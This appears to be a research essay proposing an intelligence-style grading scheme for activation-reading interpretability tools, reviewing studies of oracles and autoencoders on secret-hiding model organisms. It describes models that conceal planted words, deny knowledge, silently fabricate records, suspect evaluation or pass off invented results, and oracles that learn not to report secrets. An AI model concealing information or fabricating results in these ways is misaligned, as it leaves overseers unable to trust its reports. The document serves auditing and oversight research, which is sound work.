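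The studies disagree about whether people give more weight to the letter or the number. Samet's captains followed the number in 72% of their choices in the first session and 78% in the second, two weeks later. On average, they gave a report graded E1 a 0.75 chance of being true and one graded A5 only 0.38. Worsening the number grade by one step lowered their estimates about as much as worsening the letter grade by two.

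Kelly and colleagues found that participants weighted the two grades much more equally. They showed grades to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, 62% of whom already knew the scales, and to 175 members of the public. Participants rated each combination from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use the information. Both grades had large effects. Among analysts, generalised eta squared, roughly the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains, was 0.51 for the letter and 0.48 for the number. Among the public, it was 0.27 and 0.26.

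Analysts did rate E1 as more accurate than A5, but only by 0.27 standard deviations. The difference disappeared for the less extreme pairs (A3 against C1, and C5 against E3) and among the public. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Samet's captains had to judge whether a particular attack would happen, whereas Kelly and colleagues showed people grades with no report attached.

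Trustworthiness was an exception. Although the question was about the information rather than its source, analysts rated the combination with the better letter as more trustworthy in all three pairs, and the public did so in two. People may therefore call a statement trustworthy because of who made it, even when its number means that other evidence contradicts it. Audits carry a similar risk when a well-known tool makes a statement that nothing else supports.

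It is unclear whether mixed grades such as A5 are especially hard to interpret, and the evidence so far gives auditors no good reason to avoid them. In 2023, Mandel and colleagues had people rate the same grades twice and found that the two ratings were closer when the letter and number matched, as in A1 or E5. Kelly and colleagues think the scoring method may have produced this result, because it tends to give lower error scores to ratings near the ends of the scale, where ratings of A1 and E5 usually fall. With a different method, they found that partly matching grades such as A3 gave the most stable ratings. Among analysts, the error for these grades was 0.65 standard deviations lower than for fully matching grades and 0.28 lower than for opposed grades such as A5. The new method mildly penalises extreme ratings, so it may favour the middle, and Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

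### A version for tools that read activations

Nobody appears to have published a version of the Admiralty Code for tools that describe a model's internals, so this one is a proposal. It keeps the letter and the number and adds a word for the kind of claim (text, state or causal), so a full grade looks like "C6 state".

Each letter grades a tool's reliability on one kind of question and one kind of target model. The ministry driver deserves his B for reports about visitors, but he has no record on the minister's plans and should get an F for them. Samet similarly suggested that services might keep separate reliability ratings for different categories of information from the same source. Verbalizers need separate letters even more, because their developers train them on substitute tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, researchers may have tested an oracle on finding secret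 words in small fine-tuned models, but never on detecting whether a large model suspects it is being tested. The oracle would then have a letter based on test results for the first question and an F for the second.

The number applies to one statement and depends only on evidence from outside the tool. If a tool's good record also improved the number, a reader who used both grades would count that record twice.

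| Letter | How often the tool was right in tests with known answers, on the same kind of question and target | Number | What evidence from outside the tool shows about the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over 80% of the time | 1 | A check that could have refuted it supports it |
| B | 60% to 80% | 2 | Most of the evidence supports it |
| C | 40% to 60% | 3 | The evidence is mixed |
| D | 20% to 40% | 4 | Most of the evidence counts against it |
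| E | Under 20%, or no better than the text-only baseline | 5 | A check refutes it |
| F | No such tests exist | 6 | No other evidence bears on it |

The bands for the letters are arbitrary, but they match how Samet's captains read the original scale. The probabilities they gave for reports from sources graded A to E averaged 0.86, 0.73, 0.57, 0.36 and 0.18, and each average falls within the band for its letter.

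The text-only baseline in the row for E is the score an AI gets on the same questions when it has the transcript but not the activations. The percentage of correct answers is not enough to set a grade, because random guessing on yes-or-no questions with equally common answers would be right half the time and earn a C. A tool that cannot beat the baseline may often be right, but its correct answers are no evidence that it has read anything from the activations. This rule applies only to state and causal claims, because an AI with the transcript can answer nearly any question about what the text says.

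The third part of the grade keeps evidence for one claim from counting as evidence for another. In the browser game case, the NLA's phrase "never actually ran it in the session" gets a 1 as a text claim because the transcript confirms it. Unless the auditor has other evidence, the state claim that the model represented the run as fictitious and the causal claim that it wrote the note to pass off an invented result both get a 6.

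The phrase "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", from the emotional-support conversation, could be graded F3 as a state claim. It gets an F because no test with known answers covers unplanted suspicions in long conversations like this one. It gets a 3 because the other evidence is weak and mixed. The model's visible reasoning mentions that the conversation might be a test, but only late and briefly.

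### Which checks count towards each grade

The letter depends on tests run before the audit, mostly on model organisms. The auditor has to decide whether those tests resemble the present case, because a result from one layer, or from a tool's original target model, may not apply to another layer or to a fine-tuned copy. A team can assign the letter before anyone reads the tool's output, since the letter does not depend on the statement. This should make the grades easier to keep separate than they were for the captains, who had to judge a source and its report together.

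The right check for the number depends on the claim. The auditor can settle most text claims from the transcript. For a state claim, the auditor can vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts, or use a different kind of tool. Either check can support the claim but rarely justifies a 1. A causal claim gets a 1 only if the auditor changes the internal state and the behaviour changes as predicted, as in the odd-number experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Even then, the 1 applies only to the setting tested.

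Repeated answers from the same tool do not improve the number, because they all come from one source. Plausibility should not improve it either, because a verbalizer's invented details usually fit the subject, whereas a human liar may tell a story that makes no sense. Ignoring plausibility departs from military practice. *Intelligence source and information reliability* describes the US Army's version of the code, in which information graded 1 must be logical as well as confirmed.

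Clear criteria may not be enough to make auditors agree. The flow diagram did not help Baker and Mace's officers, and nobody has tested whether two auditors would give the same statement the same number under this scheme. Samet also warned that evaluators can use F and 6 to avoid a difficult evaluation. In audits, F or 6 will often be the honest grade, so an auditor who gives either one should name the test or evidence that would allow a definite grade.

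### Do two symbols hide too much?

A letter and a number leave out useful detail. A tool that is right 61% of the time gets the same B as one that is right 79% of the time, and an F does not show whether researchers have tested the tool on something similar or not tested it at all. Army captains took "fairly reliable" to mean anything from 0.40 to 0.80, and readers of a safety document could misread a letter just as badly.

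Auditors can fix this by writing the measured rates beside the grade wherever they exist. An invented example is "B2 state; right on 70% of 200 test questions, text-only baseline 45%". Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, argue that numerical probabilities are more precise than words and take less space, and that people can score them afterwards. When the letter is F, the auditor can give the result of the nearest available test and state how it differs from the present case. The symbols then serve as a summary, and readers who need more detail can look at the figures.

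Samet would go further and replace both grades with one probability that the report is true, based on all available information, including the source's record. If nothing else is known, the analyst could use that record as the best estimate. An auditor can do much the same with a statement graded C6, provided that it resembles the statements used to test the tool. If the tool was right about 55% of the time in those tests, 55% is a reasonable starting point, though a claim that was very unlikely to begin with should get a lower probability.

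Samet recognised that evaluators might find it hard to give accurate probabilities. If they do it well, about 70% of the reports they rate at 70% should prove true. An army can eventually check this because it learns whether the enemy attacked the camp. A single figure for a claim that a model privately suspected a test would look exact, but nobody could check whether such figures were accurate.

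Two grades also help an auditor decide what to do next, which a single probability does not. Suppose an auditor believes two statements equally, but one is graded F2 and the other B6. The first already has support from other evidence but comes from an untested tool, so testing the tool on model organisms would help most. The second comes from a tool with a good record, so it would be more useful to look for other evidence about that statement.

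## Whether a tool reads the model or guesses from the text

A verbalizer can often be right by guessing from the text, without reading the target model's state. Similarly, an informant in a foreign ministry can earn a good record by repeating the newspapers, so that record is no evidence that he has heard anything inside the building. Before giving a verbalizer a letter grade, an auditor needs to know how often it is right and whether its correct answers depended on the activations.

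A verbalizer can guess instead of reading the model. It can recover text from the activation and paraphrase it, which is called text inversion. It can also answer from its own knowledge as a language model, or follow a cue in a leading question from the auditor.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for these effects in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a study from the research training programme MATS. They tested the public oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models, on tasks unlike those the oracles were trained on. Before applying any control, they questioned an oracle 77 times about 33 written solutions to problems in geometry, physics, logic and other subjects. An AI judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. An answer that says only that the model is unsure about its approach fits almost any difficult problem, so no test can show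 it to be wrong. More specific answers were often invented. For example, during a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described the letters in the word BANANA.

### Giving the question to a reader of the transcript

The main control for text inversion is the text-only baseline, the score of an AI that gets the question and the transcript but no activations. To work out where a verbalizer could beat this baseline, Denamganaï extends the idea of claims that an activation settles to S(X), the set of claims settled by any data X that a monitor reads. If X includes the transcript, S(X) contains everything in S(transcript), and the monitor can have an advantage only on claims that X settles but the transcript alone does not. These can include claims about a secret that fine-tuning has put into a model's weights, but not claims about the topic of a conversation, which the transcript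 already settles.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can answer the questions in some published tests from the transcript alone. The paper defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it. It tests two forerunners of activation oracles, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes puts one activation into a copy of a model, without further training, and lets the copy complete a sentence. LIT trains the copy on LatentQA and gives it the activations of every token. The questions cover six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete named in the text.

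With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and a text-only copy of the model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, another small model, the text-only copy averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LIT, and the two had about the same average over the six categories. Reconstructing the input text would therefore be enough to explain LIT's scores, though LIT may not work this way.

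Jakkli and colleagues tested an oracle on a harder task, where access to the activations could help more. They asked it why Qwen was about to backtrack (abandon a line of reasoning) at points where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After they removed every case that an AI could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300 backtracking points. The oracle found some reasons that the text-only AI missed, but too rarely for an auditor to rely on it.

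The result of this control depends on which model reads the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the request, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. This shows that the NLA can bring out information that Qwen encodes but does not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor who can use Opus needs the NLA much less for these questions.

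Even a baseline that uses the same model may be too weak, because the oracle has had extra training. Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only baseline on the same objective as their oracle and gave it all the text up to the point in question. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they ran this test early in the project and do not regard it as strong evidence. The baseline was a copy of the target model, so it could compute similar activations from the text. If such baselines always matched oracles, oracles would still help researchers find which activation holds a piece of information, but they would not improve monitoring.

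The comparison can also underrate the oracle if it receives too few activations. On a backtracking task, Bauer and colleagues scored the original oracle at 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched a text-only copy of Qwen3-8B at about 20 activations and outscored it at 50. A failure with one activation may therefore mean only that the relevant information was spread over several tokens.

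### Running the tool without the right activations

To test whether a verbalizer is answering from its own knowledge, an auditor can ask it the same question without supplying any activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with subjects that are censored in China, such as the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Qwen models have learned facts about these subjects that they deny or refuse to discuss. The oracle being tested stated censored facts both with and without Qwen's activations, and on two of the three subjects it sometimes revealed more without them. It had started as a copy of Qwen, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship. Its correct answers were therefore not evidence that it had read hidden knowledge from Qwen's activations.

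Swapping in activations from another input is often a better control than removing them, because a verbalizer may behave oddly when it receives none. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a method that passes this test, although the method uses a simpler decoder instead of a verbalizer. Researchers decoded a list of likely words from DeepSeek V3's activations while the model processed filler such as rows of dots. An AI judge then used the list to infer the result of the model's hidden computation. The judge was right in 74.6% of cases with the correct list and 0.6% with a list from another example, so its answers depended on the list. However, a swap does not rule out text inversion, because the other input's activations also encode different text.

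An oracle in the MATS study in effect failed a swap test. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from the activations, it produced "10" and "12" for every problem, including those whose true answers were 138 and −8369.

Li and colleagues separated a verbalizer's knowledge from the target's by inventing people and training the target on their biographies. In one version, each person's name hinted at the facts, as real names do. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only model. When they shuffled the facts so that names no longer hinted at them, LIT's score fell to 3%. Its answers then fitted the original pairing of names and facts better than the shuffled one the target learned. When both the people and the facts were pure fantasy, LIT scored zero in all six categories.

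In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer was taught the fantasy facts, not the target. A tool that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero. LIT gave the right answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the category. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses, but even those had to come from the verbalizer, because the target had never seen the invented answers.

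The zero scores are weaker evidence that LIT cannot read a target's knowledge, because the activations may have held little about these facts in an easily readable form. In a larger version of the fantasy test, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the activations, and it was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

The cross-model test is also hard to interpret. When Ministral was trained to read Llama's activations, LIT's score on currencies fell from 79% to zero, and its scores in the other categories were between 5% and 20%. These results do not show whether LIT normally reads privileged information, because a tool that relied on text inversion would also fail if it could not decode another model's activations. But an auditor should not assume that a verbalizer tested on one model will work on another.

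### Keeping the words and changing the state

A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes the problem the model has read. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a fact needed for the solution. For instance, one version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its floor area. They then took 54 short passages from Qwen's solutions, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted either version. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about missing information for both versions. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

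The oracle appears to ignore its activations, but the activations may not have differed in the way the test assumed. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their own benchmark, say that in this task the model lacks a fact and does not realise it. If Qwen did not realise it lacked the fact, an accurate oracle would have had no confusion to report. The 59% false-alarm rate is harder to explain this way.

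A tool can also pass this control by recovering words from further back. Jakkli and colleagues took solutions in which the oracle had correctly explained why Qwen was about to backtrack. They planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning and left the words being examined, such as ". Wait,", unchanged. In 15 edited solutions, every correct change in the oracle's explanation repeated a keyword from just before those words. In one case, Qwen had been checking 17 × 23 with an algebraic identity, and the edit made it check the last digit instead. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but "units digit" was in the text immediately before the activations it received.

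To rule out text inversion entirely, researchers must keep the whole text the same while the model's state differs, for example by giving the same text to models with different secrets. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* did this with three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All three received identical prompts that contained none of these words. NLA explanations named the copy's own secret at 12% to 25% of the tokens and another copy's secret at 2.8% at most. The same verbalizer was used for all three copies, so neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference.

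Activation oracles can also recover information from a model that its text doesn't reveal. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a word but give hints about it. Even when they prompted the copies to write neutral text, an oracle trained only on the original model could usually recover the word.

Another test is to steer the model, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to its activations while it writes. Jakkli and colleagues steered Qwen towards talking like a pirate, at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15, the text was nearly identical to the unsteered version and an AI that read it noticed no change, but the oracle detected the shift. By 0.5, the text was fully pirate-like. The result at 0.15 is good evidence that the oracle read something from the activations, although the test involved only one concept. Denamganaï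 recommends also checking that the steering produced the intended state, for example by judging what the model writes next, and that the altered activations still resemble those the verbalizer learned from.

### Changing the question

An oracle's answer can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), researchers tested an oracle on activations from text in which the model had already written its choice, so a working oracle should have found it. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. A closed question that named the possible answers passed the team's check, which required roughly 10 correct answers. An auditor therefore needs to test each wording on a case with a known answer. Otherwise, a failure to find something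 may only mean that the question was badly worded.

With closed questions, the oracle may be biased toward one of the options whatever the activations contain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with part of this by asking whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed. Averaging the two results cancels a bias toward the last option, but not a general bias toward the word "evaluation", which an auditor could measure by asking the same question about ordinary conversations. The question also assumes that the model has a belief about whether it is being evaluated.

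A fixed preference for one answer can hide information too. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen oracles often answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right exactly half the time. But it tended to give "Yes" a relatively higher score when the correct answer was yes than when it was no. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

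They offer the oracle's habit of answering "No" as the main explanation for the poor sycophancy results in the MATS study, but it does not fully account for them. Jakkli and colleagues used prompts on which Qwen changed its answer to match a user's stated preference, then defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle, given Qwen's whole response, separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.60. A habit of answering "No" should not affect AUC. The small sample may be a better explanation, since there were only ten prompts of each kind. If each prompt counts once, the standard error is about 0.13, so the true AUC could be anywhere from chance to about 0.85.

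Small samples also weaken the positive results. Jakkli and colleagues found that, given four options, an oracle chose the right reason for backtracking 66% of the time, while an AI that saw only the same few words, such as ". Wait", did so 47% of the time. With 15 questions, that is a difference of about three correct answers.

### What a failed control does to the grade

If a tool fails a control, its statement adds nothing to what the auditor could have learned from the text, but the statement may still be true. Suppose an AI reads the emotional-support conversation without seeing the target's activations and also calls it a synthetic conversation under evaluation. The NLA's phrase would then be poor evidence that the target suspected a test, since the tool might have produced it from the text alone. But the target read the same conversation and might have noticed the same signs, so the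 text reader's success makes it slightly more plausible that the target suspected a test.

A failed control should lower the letter without changing the number. If there is no other evidence, a state claim from a tool that fails the text-only baseline gets an E6 rather than an E5, because nothing has refuted the claim.

| Result of the control | Letter for state and causal claims of that kind |
|---|---|
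| An AI with only the transcript does as well as the tool | E |
| The tool does as well with no activations, or with another input's | E |
| The tool gives the same answer for identical words, and another method shows that the relevant state differed | E |
| The tool gives the same answer for identical words, and nothing shows that the state differed | F, unless other tests apply |
| The tool misses a known answer under the wording that the auditor used | F for that wording |
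| Nobody has run a text-only baseline | F |

The last row is strict, because many tools have a published success rate and no baseline. But without one, the auditor cannot tell whether a tool that is right 70% of the time deserves a B or an E. Once a tool passes the controls, the auditor can set its grade from its accuracy.

An auditor also learns little from a low letter about what a tool leaves out. Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a secret-keeping model can make it worse at reporting that model's secret, the opposite of what they expected. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model found the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A simple classifier could still detect the word inside the same-secret oracles, so they had received the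 information and learned not to report it. An auditor who trains an oracle on the model under investigation could therefore make the oracle less likely to report that model's secret.

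## How often a tool has been right, and whether it knows

Since the choice of training model can change an oracle's accuracy so much, a track record applies only to one version of a tool. Researchers build one by running the tool on model organisms and comparing each answer with the planted one. They repeat this for each type of question, each layer and each target model.

Auditors need separate counts of missed flaws and false alarms, because a single accuracy figure can hide either. Suppose a tool flags 8 of 10 models that have a planted flaw and 9 of 90 models that have none. It is right about 89 of the 100 models, but only 8 of its 17 flags are correct. A tool that never flagged anything would be right about 90 models and miss every flaw.

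The share of true accusations also depends on how common flaws are. If 1 model in 100 had a flaw instead of 1 in 10, a tool with the same hit rate (80% of flawed models) and false-alarm rate (10% of sound models) would flag about 107 of every 1,000 models, and only 8 of those accusations would be true. An auditor who knows both rates can redo this calculation for any assumption about how common flaws are, but knowing only the overall accuracy is not enough.

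Every target model in the most widely used test of activation oracles hides a secret word, so the test measures only misses, not how often an oracle would invent a secret for a model that has none. Such false alarms can be frequent. In the MATS study, an oracle reported that information was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

### What the first oracles got right

*Activation Oracles* tested its oracles on four auditing tasks, three of which used secret-keeping models from earlier research. The researchers asked each model for its secret, which it did not reveal, then gave the oracle the activations from that prompt and asked it one direct question.

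In the first task, copies of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. In the second, the target model answered as though the user were a man or a woman but denied knowing which. The oracle was right 97% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In the third, Llama 3.3 70B followed an extra instruction written in base64, a standard way of encoding text. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box tool. An AI given only the transcript might also be able to decode the base64, so this result needs a text-only baseline before it can receive a letter grade.

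On one of these three tasks, a black-box method did better than the oracle. It had the target model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

The fourth task used six models trained to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. An investigator agent read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the training had been about. Its reports averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier tool. A 2 means that the agent found the topic but did not notice anything wrong with the advice. The team considers this close to the best achievable score, because five of the six models behaved normally outside their topic. But an auditor who learned only that a model had been trained on finance would not know that its advice was bad.

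The oracles did worse on invented biographies. The researchers taught target models facts about 100 fictional people, shuffled so that a name gave no clue to the facts, and then showed the models only a name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The target models may have caused some of the errors. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so their activations may not have encoded the facts robustly.

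These scores probably overstate the oracles' accuracy slightly, because the researchers could use known answers to choose their settings. For each secret-keeping task, they wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. They also found that the oracle did better on the secret-word task when it read a single token, but better on most other tasks when it read the whole prompt. An auditor looking for an unknown secret cannot make these choices the same way.

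The wording of the question alone can change a tool's letter grade. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. In one test, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Ten points is half the width of a letter band, so a tool that scores 55% with one wording could get a C or a B with another.

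### A wider set of tests

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests for oracles, to measure their improved training recipe. The tests include naming a secret word, predicting the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, and describing that reasoning in specific terms. Scores are adjusted so that guessing earns about zero. The original recipe scored 0.244 and the improved one 0.435. The new question-and-answer training data alone raised the score to 0.310.

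Hallucinations at first became more frequent with the new data. Bauer and colleagues think this is because the oracle's claims became more specific, so a judge could mark more of them as false. A vague oracle can have a low count of false statements because little in its answers can be checked. After the researchers made further changes, the hallucination score (higher is better) rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and answers also became more specific.

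An auditor should not convert the overall AObench score into a letter grade, because it averages over very different questions. Scores on individual tests are more useful, although Bauer and colleagues warn that AI judges mark open-ended answers inconsistently.

### Tests on faults that nobody planted

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on faults that Qwen3-8B shows without special training. Besides the questions about bloggers, books and essay writers, they tested whether an NLA could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. They counted the hint as the cause if Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. An AI judge read the NLA's explanation at the last square and estimated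 whether the hint had caused the error. The test used 438 cases of each kind.

This test checks a causal claim against a known answer, which few tests do. Scores stopped improving after 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, and no change to the training recipe helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They cite an experiment in which several tools, including NLAs, did no better than a reader of the transcript at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. On the letter scale, the tools get an E for causal claims of this kind.

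Their third test looked for silent fabrication. They gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete because a necessary tool was broken, and kept those in which it reliably invented a record or status without saying so. They checked whether NLA explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The false-alarm rate, measured on transcripts without fabrication, was about 1%. Misses are harder to interpret because the researchers know that Qwen invented the value, but not whether it represented the value as invented, so an explanation that doesn't mention fabrication may be accurate. Results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

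The improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations from earlier tokens. In the last 50 rounds of training, Claude Opus 4.8 also scores each explanation for accuracy. It checks claims about the text against the text, and predictions against four continuations that Qwen wrote. The improved NLA beat the ordinary one on most tests, and a larger share of its claims about the text were true.

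That improvement is in claims about the text. Opus is instructed not to add or subtract points for claims it cannot check, including claims about the model's inner state. Training an NLA to be accurate about text might also make it more accurate about inner states, but these results do not show that. Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked worse because it made the explanations vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA named Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout training mentioned only a "likely university setting".

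More training for reconstruction did not always make explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs over 500 rounds, and every score rose in the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method Qwen had used to solve a mathematics problem. Scores for secret words continued to rise for most of the training. The declines probably occurred because an explanation has limited space, and details that help the reconstructor, such as quotations from the text, can displace details that would help an auditor.

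Auditors should not treat a high FVE as a substitute for a track record. They also need to know which stage of training the track record comes from.

### Measuring an oracle's confidence

A tool's track record gives its average accuracy, but an auditor usually wants to know whether a particular answer is right. A measure of confidence would help if it were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues compared five such measures on oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. For each model, they used 20 copies, each hiding a different word. Combining the 20 words with 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples per method and oracle. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, compared with 5% for guessing from the list of words.

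Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure how far an oracle falls short of this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Suppose an oracle gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, then gives five with 30% confidence and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.10, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

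An oracle can have a low ECE even when its confidence does not help anyone decide which answers to believe. For example, an oracle that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence has an ECE of zero. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

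| Source of the confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high", out of five labels | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.40 to 0.53 |

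Scoring the candidates works best because it excludes useless answers. Suppose an oracle gives 40% probability to "secret", which is not a candidate, 10% to "moon", and 5% to the other 19 candidates combined. Its most common free-text answer will be "secret". If the auditor compares only the candidates, "moon" wins with 10/15, or 67%. The real oracles failed much like this. At least 98% of their wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and scoring the candidates found the right word in 32% to 48% of those cases. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose from 22% to 59%, which would raise the letter grade from D to C.

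The auditor has to supply the list of candidate words, however, and in these tests the list always contained the answer. The method always picks a candidate, so it would pick one even if the model had no secret or the secret was not on the list. The method's confidence might be low in such cases, but Torrielli and colleagues did not test this.

Without a list, an auditor can ask the oracle the same question 20 times and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as a measure of its confidence. Counting samples includes every wording of an answer, while the probability of any single wording covers only part of the total. The result depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. If it is too low, the oracle repeats itself even when it is wrong. Torrielli and colleagues found that five known secret words were enough to choose a good temperature, and that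 ten samples gave most of the benefit.

Bauer and colleagues filtered answers by agreement among ten samples. On their secret-word test, 46.6% of all answers were right, compared with 94.3% of those where at least eight samples agreed, but only 19.4% of cases passed this filter. Such agreement can justify a better letter, because the auditor is using the tool's record on similar answers, but it should not improve the number.

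An oracle's stated confidence is nearly useless. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. The one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. In one pair of samples, it gave 100% confidence to both a right and a wrong answer about the hidden word "blue", while agreement among samples gave the right answer 75% and the wrong one 10%.

Torrielli and colleagues blame chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right. The oracle's internal probabilities do contain some information about its errors. When the researchers had it choose among five confidence labels, from "very low" to "very high", it nearly always favored "very high", but more strongly when its answer was right.

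An auditor searching for an unknown flaw has neither candidates nor known examples. Agreement and word probability still help the auditor decide which answers to check first, but the auditor should not treat either as the probability that an answer is true.

### From planted secrets to production models

Even a small change in the secret can alter a tool's accuracy. With agreement among samples, the oracle for Qwen3-8B found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%, while the oracle for Gemma-3-27B found "rock" 59% of the time. Because accuracy varies so much between words, 6,000 samples about 20 words are weaker evidence than they seem. The oracle for Qwen3-8B averaged 40%, and if each word counts as one test, the 95% interval is about 30% to 50%, which covers both a D and a C. Treating every sample as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 39% to 41%.

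Torrielli and colleagues also tested whether corrections to an oracle's confidence carry over to new secrets. On Qwen3-8B, with confidence measured by agreement among samples, all four corrections reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) when fitted to half the samples and tested on the rest. When fitted to ten of the secret words and tested on the other ten, three of the four raised it from 0.06 to about 0.09. The same corrections carried over well on Qwen3.6-27B.

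The best layer differs between models too. *Activation Oracles* reported better results on secrets when reading from the middle of its target models than from three-quarters of the way through. For Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues found the opposite, with 6% accuracy at the middle layer and 41% at the later one. They could choose the later layer because they knew the secrets. An auditor who used the middle layer out of habit on a production model might conclude that there was nothing to find.

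Model organisms may also be unusually easy to interpret. *Activation Oracles* notes that its models differ from their originals in only a few behaviours, whereas training a real product changes many things. Its team mixed ordinary chat into the training data of several models, because narrow training can leave obvious traces in activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tested activation oracles among other tools, concludes that how well interpretability tools work on a model organism depends strongly on how researchers trained it.

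Tests on natural faults, such as those by Bazzani and Mossing, avoid this problem but do not work on every model. For instance, the questions about bloggers and books do not measure hidden knowledge in a model that can answer them from the text. The hint test works on any model that sometimes follows misleading hints, and the fabrication test works on any model that sometimes fabricates, so developers could run both on their own products.

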